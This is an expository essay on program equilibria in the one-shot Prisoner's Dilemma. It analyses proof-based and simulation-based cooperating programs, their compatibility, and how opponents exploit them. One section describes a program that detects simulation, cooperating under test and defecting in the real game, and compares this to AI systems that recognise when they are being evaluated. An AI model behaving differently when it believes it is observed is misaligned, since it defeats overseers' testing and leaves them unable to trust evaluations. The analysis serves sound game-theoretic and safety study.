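When programs respond to each other's code, "behaviour" becomes hard to define. A program's behaviour includes its response to every possible opponent, and some opponents respond to details of its text. For example, a program called SpaceBot might cooperate only if its opponent's code contains a double space. Suppose two ε-grounded FairBots are identical except that one has a double space. Against SpaceBot, each usually simulates SpaceBot's response to its own text and copies the result. The one with the double space therefore cooperates and the other usually defects, so the difference in spacing changes their behaviour. Another program could detect the double space without reading any text, by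 running its opponent against SpaceBot.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses an example of this kind to justify a recursive definition. A program is "simulationist" if it uses the opponent's code only by running it, and runs it only against the programs in the current game or against other simulationist programs. DefectBot qualifies because it does not use the opponent's code at all. A program that runs its opponent against DefectBot then qualifies too, and so on. SpaceBot does not qualify, and neither does any program that runs its opponent against SpaceBot. Filan suggested a similar definition of "impartial" programs, which starts from one simple case and judges programs by how they act towards other impartial programs.

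A recursive definition removes the difference between the two CliqueBots. If designers compare them only by how they act towards simulationist programs, the two count as the same, because both always defect against those programs. But by that standard, they also count as the same as DefectBot.

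## Checking that independently designed cooperators cooperate with each other

Two designers may both aim at mutual cooperation and judge opponents by what their programs do, yet use different methods. One program might search for proofs while the other runs its opponent. Each cooperates with a copy of itself, but neither designer can tell from that whether the two programs will cooperate with each other. Oesterheld worked this out for five programs in his 2022 note on compatibility.

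### Four programs that cooperate in every pairing

DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another if PrudentBot's second test is relaxed. The original test requires a proof that the opponent always defects against DefectBot, which ε-grounded FairBot cannot pass because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's relaxed test requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, a threshold the designer chooses.

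His theorem requires that 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. Any two of the four programs then cooperate with certainty and are in equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. The table gives the row program's average payoff first.

| | DupocBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
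| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1 − ε, 1 + 3ε |
| **CliqueBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 + 3ε, 1 − ε | 3, 3 |

Before the note, Critch and colleagues had shown that DupocBot and CIMCIC cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues had shown the same for DupocBot and PrudentBot. Oesterheld added the results for PrudentBot with CIMCIC and for each of the three proof-based programs with ε-grounded FairBot. The equilibrium claim follows because no program can average more than 3 against any of the four.

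Designers also don't have to agree on the settings of a shared design. Two PrudentBots cooperate whatever their thresholds. Two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate if neither ε exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero. If one uses ε = 0, so that it always runs its opponent, and the other uses ε = 0.01, the chain of simulations still ends. It takes about 200 runs on average, compared with 100 when both use 0.01.

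### Two of the proofs

The proof for CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot is short and does not need Löb's theorem.

1. ε-grounded FairBot either returns C at once or runs CIMCIC and copies its action. If CIMCIC cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates in both cases.
2. Anyone can prove this conditional from the code of ε-grounded FairBot. It is also exactly the statement that CIMCIC searches for, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".
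3. CIMCIC finds the proof and returns C.
4. ε-grounded FairBot returns C, either because of its coin or because it copies CIMCIC.

DupocBot needs more, because it searches for an unconditional proof that its opponent cooperates. Let S be the statement "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot".

1. If S has a proof, DupocBot finds it and returns C. This follows from DupocBot's code.
2. If DupocBot returns C, then S is true. This follows from the code of ε-grounded FairBot, as in the first proof.
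3. Together, these give "if S has a proof, then S is true", and the formal system can prove this conditional.
4. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
5. DupocBot finds the proof and returns C, and ε-grounded FairBot returns C as well.

Oesterheld treats a program's coin flips as an extra input, an infinite string of random bits, so that Peano arithmetic, which has no built-in notion of randomness, can prove things about the program. If ε is 1/128, the program returns C when the first seven bits are all zero and otherwise runs its opponent. A proof that it cooperates must cover both the strings that start with seven zeros and all the others.

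Both proofs rely on ε-grounded FairBot cooperating whenever its opponent does, so playing against it is much like playing against a copy, as Oesterheld remarks. A program without this property needs its own proof for each partner. PrudentBot, for instance, defects against CooperateBot (a later section explains why a designer might want that), although CooperateBot reaches mutual cooperation with DupocBot, CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot. A designer who has checked a new program against those three therefore still has to check it against PrudentBot.

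The theorem is reassuring, but it covers only these four programs in one symmetric two-player game. Mutual cooperation is the obvious target in that game, and all four programs are designed to reach it. Oesterheld notes that none of these methods is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. He also mostly ignores limits on proof length, which matter a good deal.

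### A threshold that is too strict

Suppose one designer submits PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 and the other submits ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1. Against DefectBot, ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability 0.9. PrudentBot needs a proof that this probability is at least 0.95, and no such proof exists, so PrudentBot defects. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the defection. The average payoffs are:

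- PrudentBot: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3
- ε-grounded FairBot: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Both players would have got 3 if ε had been 0.05 or θ had been 0.9. Neither setting looks unreasonable, and each program cooperates with a copy of itself, so testing a program only against itself would not reveal the problem. The designer of ε-grounded FairBot can guard against it by choosing a small ε, and the designer of PrudentBot by choosing a lower θ.

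Oesterheld's note is inconsistent about the boundary case θ = 1 − ε. He lists it as a failure in his proposition on this pairing, but his proof of failure covers only θ > 1 − ε, and he counts equality as a success in his main theorem. The main theorem is right for the program as he wrote it. With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability exactly 0.9, which satisfies "at least 0.9". Relying on this would still be unwise, because another author might write "more than θ", and the two programs would then fail to cooperate.

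### Search limits that are too short

Two DupocBots cooperate only if their search limit of k characters is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends this result to pairs of different programs. A program is "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. Two G-fair programs cooperate if their values of k, which can differ, are both above a common threshold.

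The theorem requires G(ℓ), the allowance for the opponent's length, to exceed 6f(2^ℓ), where f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k but more slowly than k. If f(k) = (log₂ k)², for example, G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ², which is six million extra characters for an opponent with 1,000 characters of code. A designer who fixes one limit for all opponents therefore has no guarantee of cooperation with long programs.

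Duclaux and colleagues proved the theorem for two DupocBots in a fully specified proof system, but they showed only that a threshold for k exists, not how large it is. One step of their argument requires the system to verify its own proofs, and their bound on the resources this takes is a polynomial of degree 16. Ignoring constants, (log₂ k)^16 does not fall below k until k is about 10^32, so a limit chosen to satisfy this bound would be useless in practice. The true threshold may be far lower.

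PrudentBot has a further problem. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot. The idealised PrudentBot manages this with the stronger proof system of its second test. If both programs have the same limit k, PrudentBot has to fit the proof into k characters, and Duclaux and colleagues use the following program to show that this is not always possible:

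```
AntiBot(opponent):
    search for a proof, of at most k characters,
        that AntiBot(AntiBot) = D
    if the search finds one: return C
    else: return D
```

When AntiBot plays its own copy, it searches for a proof of the statement "AntiBot defects against its copy". If it found one, it would return C, making the statement false, but a sound system cannot prove a false statement. The search therefore fails and AntiBot returns D, which makes the statement true. If every failed search of length k had a proof of its failure within k characters, this statement would also have a proof within k characters, and the search would have found it.

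Whether the proofs PrudentBot needs are short enough depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own short proofs ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues therefore conclude that PrudentBot's pairings with DupocBot, CIMCIC and its own copy all end in mutual cooperation if the proofs fit, and all end in mutual defection if they do not. They assume mutual defection by default. If the limit for PrudentBot's second search is raised to make the proofs fit, DupocBot must be able to prove, within its own limit, that the longer search succeeds.

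The other proof-based results are better supported. DupocBot and CIMCIC still cooperate with each other and with their own copies if k is large enough. PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot should also cooperate with each other, because ε-grounded FairBot doesn't search for proofs, so PrudentBot can determine what it does against DefectBot by following its code.

A designer can check whether the limit is too short by trying easy opponents first. If DupocBot does not cooperate with CooperateBot, its limit is too short for even the simplest proof. If it cooperates with CooperateBot but not with a copy of itself, the limit is too short for the argument from Löb's theorem. If it fails only against partners with long code, the limit should grow with the length of the opponent's code.

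Running these tests is rarely practical because an exhaustive search takes far too long at any useful k. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved the outcomes and checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on the unsolved problem.

### Time limits

Two copies of ε-grounded FairBot always cooperate if they can run for as long as they need. With a limit of N runs, counting the original, each program fails to finish with probability (1 − ε)^N. Suppose N is 100 and a program that doesn't finish counts as a defector. The choice of ε then affects both the time limit and PrudentBot's threshold:

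| ε | Average number of runs | Chance of needing more than 100 | Highest θ that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 13% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.90 |

At ε = 0.01, each program defects in 37% of games although neither designer intended it, and the average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.27. A very small ε is therefore not always the cautious choice. Under this time limit, 0.05 would be better, unless the designer expects to meet PrudentBots with a threshold above 0.95.

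A program can also avoid most of the simulation. Oesterheld suggests in his interview with Filan that it could first analyse the code and detect that both programs will only pass an action up the chain. It could then draw the chain's length at random, or infer directly that the answer is C.

Proof-based opponents cause a different delay. To simulate DupocBot, ε-grounded FairBot must run DupocBot's whole proof search, which is very slow in the simplest version. But the argument from Löb's theorem holds whatever order DupocBot tries the proofs in, and Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots that try the proof of their own mutual cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. This works best when the programs are nearly the same, and Critch and colleagues expect a trade-off between search speed and how much the two programs can differ.

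If DupocBot finishes in time but ε-grounded FairBot does not, DupocBot can do worse than it would under mutual defection. DupocBot correctly proves that its opponent's code returns C, but not that it does so within the time limit. DupocBot therefore cooperates, its opponent counts as a defector, and DupocBot gets 0.

Defections caused by time limits are fairly easy to detect. A designer can run the program against a copy of itself a thousand times, count the defections, and repeat the test with twice as much time. If there are fewer defections the second time, the time limit was the cause.

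### Searching for the wrong proof first

Two CupodBots defect against each other because they search for a proof of defection, and by Löb's theorem they find one. A designer can make the same mistake in a program that looks more careful than DupocBot:

```
CautiousBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(CautiousBot) = D
    if the search finds one: return D
    search for a proof that opponent(CautiousBot) = C
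    if the search finds one: return C
    return D
```

CautiousBot defects against its copy because it first searches for a proof that its opponent defects. If "CautiousBot defects against its copy" has a proof, this search finds it and the program defects, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs defect. If the designer puts the search for a proof of cooperation first, the same argument leads both to cooperate. The search for defection isn't needed to avoid cooperating with a proven defector, because the program defects anyway when it finds no proof of cooperation.

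The exact wording of the statement CupodBot tries to prove also matters. CupodBot finds no proof that ε-grounded FairBot defects, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates blindly. CupodBot therefore cooperates, and so does ε-grounded FairBot. The designer could instead use the statement "my opponent defects with probability at least 1 − ε", with the opponent's value of ε. If this statement has a proof, CupodBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot then defects with probability exactly 1 − ε. The statement is therefore true whenever it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem it does have one, and CupodBot defects.

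A designer can find this kind of mistake by going through the program's searches in order and checking whether finding each proof would make the program do what the statement predicts its copy will do. The first search that passes this check decides how two copies play, provided the limit is large enough, so it should be a search for a proof that the other program cooperates.

### Code that is hard to prove things about

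Critch and colleagues write that DupocBot rewards "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify within its proof-search limit. They note that a program made of "spaghetti code" gets no reward even if it would have cooperated. In his conversation with Oesterheld, Filan concludes that a program that is likely to meet proof searchers should be easy to prove things about.

A short program can also be hard to verify. Duclaux and colleagues consider CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot:

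```
CupodTrollBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent's code is CupodBot's
    if the search finds one: return D
    else: return C
```

CupodTrollBot always cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search fails. DupocBot would have to prove that the search fails within an equal length limit, and PrudentBot has the same difficulty with its second test. If the proof is too long, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

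CupodTrollBot's designer could have avoided this by comparing the two texts directly, since a comparison is easy to follow step by step. Cooperating when a search succeeds is generally safer than cooperating when it fails. DupocBot and CIMCIC both follow this rule, which is one reason their cooperation survives a finite limit. A designer can test a program's legibility by trying to write a proof that it cooperates with DupocBot. If the designer, who knows how the program works, cannot find a short proof, DupocBot probably won't find one either.

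## Keeping the program from being exploited

A program that cooperates with many strangers gives many of them the chance to defect while it cooperates. When one does, the program gets 0, whereas DefectBot always gets at least 1. An unexploitable program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, even if the opponent's author has studied the program's code.

### DupocBot and CIMCIC

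A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. If DupocBot's system is sound, three lines show that DupocBot is unexploitable:

1. DupocBot returns C only after it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.
2. The system is sound, so the statement it has proved is true.
3. The opponent therefore cooperates whenever DupocBot does.

Before cooperating, CIMCIC proves only that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Soundness protects it in the same way, because a proven implication is true, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent does too.

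When Critch and colleagues prove the result for CIMCIC, they misprint the condition as "if the opponent cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". Every opponent meets that condition, so a program that used it would cooperate even with DefectBot.

Both proofs hold at every search limit, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, whereas the results on mutual cooperation hold only above some threshold. If the limit is too short, DupocBot loses potential partners but is not exposed to defectors. The exception, described in the previous section, is an opponent that runs out of time.

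Soundness is a stronger requirement than freedom from contradiction. Barasz and colleagues mention a DupocBot that uses Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system contains no contradiction, and the program still cooperates with a DupocBot that uses a sound system. But an opponent can exploit it by searching Peano arithmetic, without any limit, for a proof that 0 = 1 and cooperating only if it finds one. The false axiom implies that this search will succeed, so DupocBot proves in its system that the opponent cooperates, and it cooperates in return. The search actually never ends, so the opponent counts as a defector.

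This attack needs an opponent that runs forever. If every opponent halts, consistency is enough to prevent the attack, because Peano arithmetic can prove what a halting program returns from the steps of its execution. A proof that the program returns the opposite action would contradict that proof.

### Cooperating by default

CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, so any opponent whose defection is hard to prove can exploit it.

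DupocBot is such an opponent. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but they could not prove it. The conjecture would follow if the two programs had to take opposite actions, because DupocBot is unexploitable and so could not be the one that cooperates. The programs are the same with C and D exchanged, but this does not guarantee opposite actions, because the exchange does not extend to the proof checker. A statement about cooperation might therefore have a proof within the limit when the matching statement about defection does not.

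Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It represents them by two symbols, one equal to 0 and the other to 1, and the axioms leave open which is which. The argument then has four steps:

1. Take any proof and exchange the two symbols throughout. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same length.
2. Exchange C and D throughout a program, including in the statement it searches for. This turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. By step 1, each search succeeds exactly when its mirror image does, so exchanging the labels in both programs reverses both actions.
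3. Apply this to the game between DupocBot and CupodBot. Exchanging the labels gives the same game with the seats swapped. CupodBot's action must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's.
4. One program cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 2 takes some care because a formal statement normally refers to a program by a number, which stays the same when two action symbols are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression containing the action symbols, so exchanging them turns the program's name into the name of its mirror image.

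If both programs have the same search limit, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0, whatever that limit is. CupodBot's designer therefore gains nothing by raising the limit if DupocBot's designer does the same. DupocBot defects only because its own search finds no proof, and any proof of that failure is too long for CupodBot to find. The theorem settles the conjecture for this proof system, but step 1 could fail in a system that treats the two actions differently.

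The argument also applies to other programs in the same framework. Any unexploitable program defects against its mirror image, which cooperates. The simplest case is DefectBot, whose mirror image is CooperateBot.

An ordinary test would probably miss CupodBot's weakness. Duclaux and colleagues worked out every pairing in a library of eight programs, and with large search limits DupocBot is the only one that exploits CupodBot. DefectBot does not, because its defection is easy to prove. A hostile designer can make the proof as long as necessary:

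```
HiddenDefectBot(opponent):
    search for a proof, of at most K characters, that 0 = 1
    if the search finds one: return C
    else: return D
```

HiddenDefectBot always defects if the proof system is sound. To prove this, CupodBot would have to show that no proof of up to K characters ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that the length of the proof CupodBot needs grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of K. So whatever limit CupodBot sets on proof length, a large enough K makes this proof too long for it to find. Searching all proofs of up to K characters would take HiddenDefectBot an enormous amount of time, but in practice convoluted code would probably hide its defection just as well.

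The same mistake can occur without any proofs. Suppose a program simulates its opponent for up to a minute and returns C if the simulation has not finished by then. An opponent that waits for 61 seconds and then defects gets 4, if the rules allow it that much time. Returning D after a failed check is the safe choice.

### Testing the opponent on a third program

A program can also judge its opponent by how it treats someone else. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DupocBot:

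```
JustBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(DupocBot) = C
    if the search finds one: return C
    else: return D
```

The test seems reasonable, since DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. But JustBot is not DupocBot, and an opponent can tell them apart by their text:

```
FalseFriendBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to DupocBot's: return C
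    else: return D
```

JustBot easily proves that FalseFriendBot cooperates with DupocBot, so it returns C. FalseFriendBot returns D because JustBot's text differs from DupocBot's. The attacker needs the exact version of DupocBot that JustBot uses in its test, which is easy to get if that version is a published standard.

JustBot and DupocBot search for a proof of the same statement, so with equal search limits they take the same action against every opponent. Yet only JustBot is exploitable, because opponents can respond to the difference in source code. An opponent that responds only to provable behaviour cannot exploit JustBot. Barasz and colleagues do not expect anyone to meet a JustBot in practice.

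A designer could still write an exploitable program by accident. Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. The printed code searches for a proof about how the opponent acts against the original DupocBot instead of against the new program. This is evidently a slip, but anyone who copied that line would give their program JustBot's weakness.

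TitForTatBot, one of the eight programs in the library, has a similar flaw. In all eight pairings that Duclaux and colleagues report, it does what its opponent does against CooperateBot. OBot, also in the library, cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the other seven, so it gets 4 against TitForTatBot.

Adding a third-party test to a direct one is harmless. PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, but it also requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot itself, and that proof alone makes it unexploitable. An extra condition can only reduce the number of programs it cooperates with. For the same reason, Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can use a much stronger proof system for the DefectBot test, which allows it to cooperate with more programs without becoming less safe. Accepting opponents that pass either test would be a mistake, because FalseFriendBot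 would then need to pass only the easier one.

### Trusting features of the code

Checks on the text fail in much the same way when an opponent can pass them and still defect. An earlier section showed this for marker strings and careless normalisation. Looking for working code instead of comments does not solve the problem. Suppose a program cooperates with any opponent that contains DupocBot's code and calls it. This opponent passes:

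```
CostumeBot(opponent):
    action = DupocBot(opponent)
    return D
```

CostumeBot runs DupocBot and ignores the result.

A check on the opponent's text is safe only if every program that passes it cooperates with the program doing the checking. Comparing the whole text with a known partner's is safe. So is checking that the opponent's code has no loops or recursion, always reaches a return statement, and contains no return statement except "return C". Such a program has to return C, so the check amounts to a short proof of cooperation. But this check accepts only programs that always cooperate. It rejects DupocBot and most other conditional cooperators because their code contains "return D".

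### Opponents that detect a simulation

ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent and copies the action, which works only if the opponent acts the same way in the simulation as in the real game. An opponent might be able to tell the two apart from a clock, the amount of free memory or the number of programs already running:

```
TwoFaceBot(opponent):
    if another program is running me: return C
    else: return D
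```

ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or runs TwoFaceBot, sees C and copies it. It therefore always cooperates, while the real TwoFaceBot always defects. The payoffs are 0 and 4 whatever the value of ε.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose TwoFaceBot recognises a simulation with probability d and otherwise defects. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)d, so TwoFaceBot averages

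1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)d].

This is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε + (1 − ε)d is above 2/3. With ε = 0.05, TwoFaceBot has to recognise about 65% of simulations to pass that threshold. Below that rate, its author would do better to cooperate, although ε-grounded FairBot still loses by meeting it.

Duclaux and colleagues make the general point that when a program is tested from the outside, its player can change what it does on untested inputs without being noticed, so tests deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real game. They compare this to AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

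ε-grounded FairBot meets half of this requirement by design, because it gives the simulated opponent its own full text, which is also what the real opponent reads. A designer who replaced that text with a simpler program to save time would be back to a third-party test. The other half depends on the rules. If programs receive only the opponent's text and fresh random bits, they have no way to recognise a simulation. If they can read a clock, the designer has to hide it or fake it.

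DupocBot does not run its opponent, so the opponent has no simulation to detect. But DupocBot's proof must be about what happens in the actual game, so if a program can read a clock, its formal description must include the clock.

### The price of ε

When opponents cannot detect simulations, the most that ε-grounded FairBot can lose is easy to calculate. Suppose the opponent cooperates with it with probability r. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)r, and the average payoffs are:

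- ε-grounded FairBot: 1 − ε + (2 + ε)r
- Opponent: 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)r

The first payoff is lowest at r = 0, so DefectBot is the worst opponent. Against it, ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε and DefectBot gets 1 + 3ε. The second payoff rises with r as long as ε is below 2/3, the limit given earlier for two copies to be in equilibrium.

Keeping ε below that limit does little to protect the designer. At ε = 0.6, ε-grounded FairBot gets only 0.4 against DefectBot, while DupocBot would get 1. A designer who expects to meet defectors therefore wants ε far below the limit.

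A small ε costs time instead, since a game between two copies takes each program 1/ε runs on average. Suppose a share s of the opponents are DefectBots and the rest are copies, and each run costs the designer c points. Ignoring the runs against DefectBot, which average fewer than two per game, the total cost per game is

sε + (1 − s)c/ε,

and the value of ε that minimises it is √((1 − s)c/s). If half of the opponents are DefectBots and a run costs 0.0001 points, the best ε is 0.01, for a total cost of 0.01 points per game. If only a tenth are DefectBots, the best ε rises to 0.03.

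Under a strict time limit, ε = 0.01 is too small. With at most 100 runs per game and DefectBots as half of the opponents, the program loses 0.37 points per game at that setting, almost all of it because copies run out of time. It loses 0.03 points at ε = 0.05 and 0.05 points at ε = 0.1. These are small losses for a program that needs no proof search, provided that the opponents cannot detect the simulation.

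### Unexploitable, in equilibrium and successful

A program can be unexploitable, be in equilibrium with its own copy, or do well against the opponents it meets. These three properties are easy to confuse, partly because the first two often occur together.

Two copies of a deterministic program take the same action, so each gets 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. If any opponent can exploit the program, the two copies are not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to that opponent's program and get 4. If the program is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, the copies are in equilibrium, because no opponent can get more than 3 against it.

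But an unexploitable program may still defect against its copy. CautiousBot from the previous section is unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. It defects against its copy because it searches for a proof of defection first. Two copies get 1 each, and either player could get 3 by switching to CooperateBot, so the pair is not in equilibrium.

A program that flips coins can be exploitable and still be in equilibrium with its copy, as ε-grounded FairBot is for any ε up to 2/3. For such programs, the worst average payoff is more informative than whether they ever cooperate with a defector. The probabilistic DupocBot, in its intended form with q = 0.9, cooperates while its copy defects in 9% of their games if the coins are independent. But it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate at least 90% of the time, so it averages at least 2.8 against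 any opponent it sometimes cooperates with and at least 1 against any other.

Being unexploitable guarantees a program that flips no coins at least 1 per game, but how much more it gets depends on the field. The outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues report for their library give the following averages with the standing payoffs, if all eight programs are equally common and the search limits are large:

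| Program | Unexploitable | In equilibrium with its copy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | yes | yes | 1.75 |
| CooperateBot | no | no | 1.88 |
| CupodBot | no | no | 1.88 |
| TitForTatBot | no | no | 2.63 |
| DupocBot | yes | yes | 2.88 |

DupocBot's average includes two pairings whose outcomes depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths. TitForTatBot scores 50% more than DefectBot, even though OBot exploits it every time. TitForTatBot would fall behind DefectBot only if OBots made up more than 53% of the field, with the other seven programs sharing the rest equally.

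## Deciding how to treat unconditional cooperators

A designer who has made a program safe from exploitation still has to decide whether it should exploit others. DupocBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with CooperateBot and get 3, although they would get 4 by defecting, as PrudentBot does.

### The case for defecting

Barasz and colleagues consider DupocBot's cooperation with CooperateBot a waste and defend their view with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than infect his friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put him in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot and the person cooperates by infecting his friends. Yet nobody would infect his friends to repay the virus for not mutating. They add that it would be different if the virus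 could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

The example fits submitted programs less well, because a player submitted each CooperateBot and gets 0 when someone exploits it. But players in a program game care only about their own payoffs, so that player's loss does not affect the calculation.

The practical argument for exploiting unconditional cooperators is that many contest entries are naive. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of programs in such contests fundamentally don't work, and he thinks an entrant should mostly try to exploit the ones that amount to CooperateBots. Cooperating with CooperateBots also lets them spread in a changing population, where defectors can then exploit them, as a later section explains.

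### Opponents that check how a program treats CooperateBot

Oesterheld also gives an argument for cooperating. Suppose a player chooses at random from a list of programs:

- Level 0 is CooperateBot.
- Level 1 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with level 0.
- Level 2 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with level 1, and so on without end.

Suppose level 0 has probability 1/2, level 1 has 1/4, level 2 has 1/8, and so on. DupocBot and every level cooperate with each other, so DupocBot averages 3. PrudentBot gets 4 from level 0, but level 1 then defects against it. PrudentBot defects too, so level 2 also defects, and the same happens at every higher level. PrudentBot therefore gets 1 from each level above 0, and its average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

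A program that defects against one level gains 1 at that level and loses 3 at the next, where the opponent now defects. Cooperating with every level is therefore a best reply if each level is at least a third as likely as the one below. If the probabilities fall by a constant factor, CooperateBot's probability can be at most 2/3, which is also the limit on ε for two ε-grounded FairBots. Oesterheld notes that the two schemes are similar. Strictly speaking, the list can't have a top level, because no program would check how the opponent treats that level.

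A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, argues that in a similar hierarchy, a program has to play suboptimally against one particular level to secure mutual cooperation at the high levels, but that the gains there should make up for the loss.

Few players would submit this list, because it is risky. It averages 0.5 against PrudentBot, whereas DefectBot would get 1. Oesterheld does not expect to see it in a contest, but if he knew that the opponent's author had studied program games, he would suspect that an apparent CooperateBot was part of a scheme like this. He imagines a contest in which programs learn who wrote the opponent and treat experts and beginners differently.

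There is a safer way to punish programs that exploit CooperateBot:

```
GuardianBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(GuardianBot) = C
    search for a proof that opponent(CooperateBot) = C
    if both searches succeed: return C
    else: return D
```

GuardianBot is unexploitable because of its first search. With long enough searches, it cooperates with a copy of itself, CooperateBot, DupocBot, CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot. It defects against PrudentBot, which fails the second test. Both programs are careful and are designed for mutual cooperation, but they defect against each other because they treat CooperateBot differently.

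### The threshold

Suppose a share q of the field is CooperateBots, and a share u is conditional cooperators that, like GuardianBot, punish any program that exploits CooperateBot. Assume DupocBot and PrudentBot do equally well against all other programs.

| Opponent | Share of the field | DupocBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | q | 3 | 4 |
| Punishes exploiters of CooperateBot | u | 3 | 1 |
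| Everyone else | 1 − q − u | the same | the same |

PrudentBot gains q and loses 2u, so it beats DupocBot only when

q > 2u.

One punisher cancels the gain from two CooperateBots. If PrudentBot plays 100 opponents once each, and 12 of them are CooperateBots, it comes out 2 points ahead if there are 5 punishers and 2 points behind if there are 7.

A designer who is unsure of the shares can use their expected values, because the difference between the two programs' payoffs is linear in q and u. Oesterheld's 30% is too high for q, since it includes programs that look for a particular word in the opponent's code and may defect when they don't find it. If a third of the programs in that 30% cooperate with everyone, q is 10%, and PrudentBot is the better choice as long as punishers are less than 5% of the field.

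The factor of 2 comes from the payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator gains 4 − 3 = 1, and turning mutual cooperation into mutual defection loses 3 − 1 = 2. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be q > u.

### Telling CooperateBot from a conditional cooperator

Ideally, a program would defect only if its opponent would cooperate anyway. In a repeated game, a player can test this. In Oesterheld's example, a tit-for-tat player defects once in round 20 to see whether the opponent reacts. A program that plays only once has to work this out from its opponent's code.

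Filan suggests that the program ask directly whether the opponent would still cooperate if it defected. Combined with CIMCIC's test, this gives:

```
ProbeBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that
        if ProbeBot(opponent) = D, then opponent(ProbeBot) = C
    if the search finds one: return D
    search for a proof that
        if ProbeBot(opponent) = C, then opponent(ProbeBot) = C
    if the search finds one: return C
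    else: return D
```

ProbeBot defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copy. Two copies act alike, so "if I defect, my copy cooperates" is true only if both cooperate. A proof of this statement would make both defect and so make it false, which means a sound system has no such proof. The second search then succeeds immediately, because "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates" follows from the copies acting alike.

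ProbeBot cannot cooperate with DupocBot, even if both can search without limit. Suppose DupocBot found a proof that ProbeBot cooperates. DupocBot would then cooperate, and ProbeBot could prove this and would defect. DupocBot would have proved a false statement, which a sound system does not allow. DupocBot therefore finds no proof, and both programs defect. Filan and Oesterheld had thought the idea might work, although Oesterheld saw possible trouble in proving that the first search fails.

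Barasz and colleagues proved that this problem is general among programs that act only on what they can prove about their own game with the opponent. If such a program reaches mutual cooperation with DupocBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Whenever the program and DupocBot both cooperate, there is a proof that DupocBot cooperates. The program can therefore prove the same thing about both opponents and has no basis for treating them differently.

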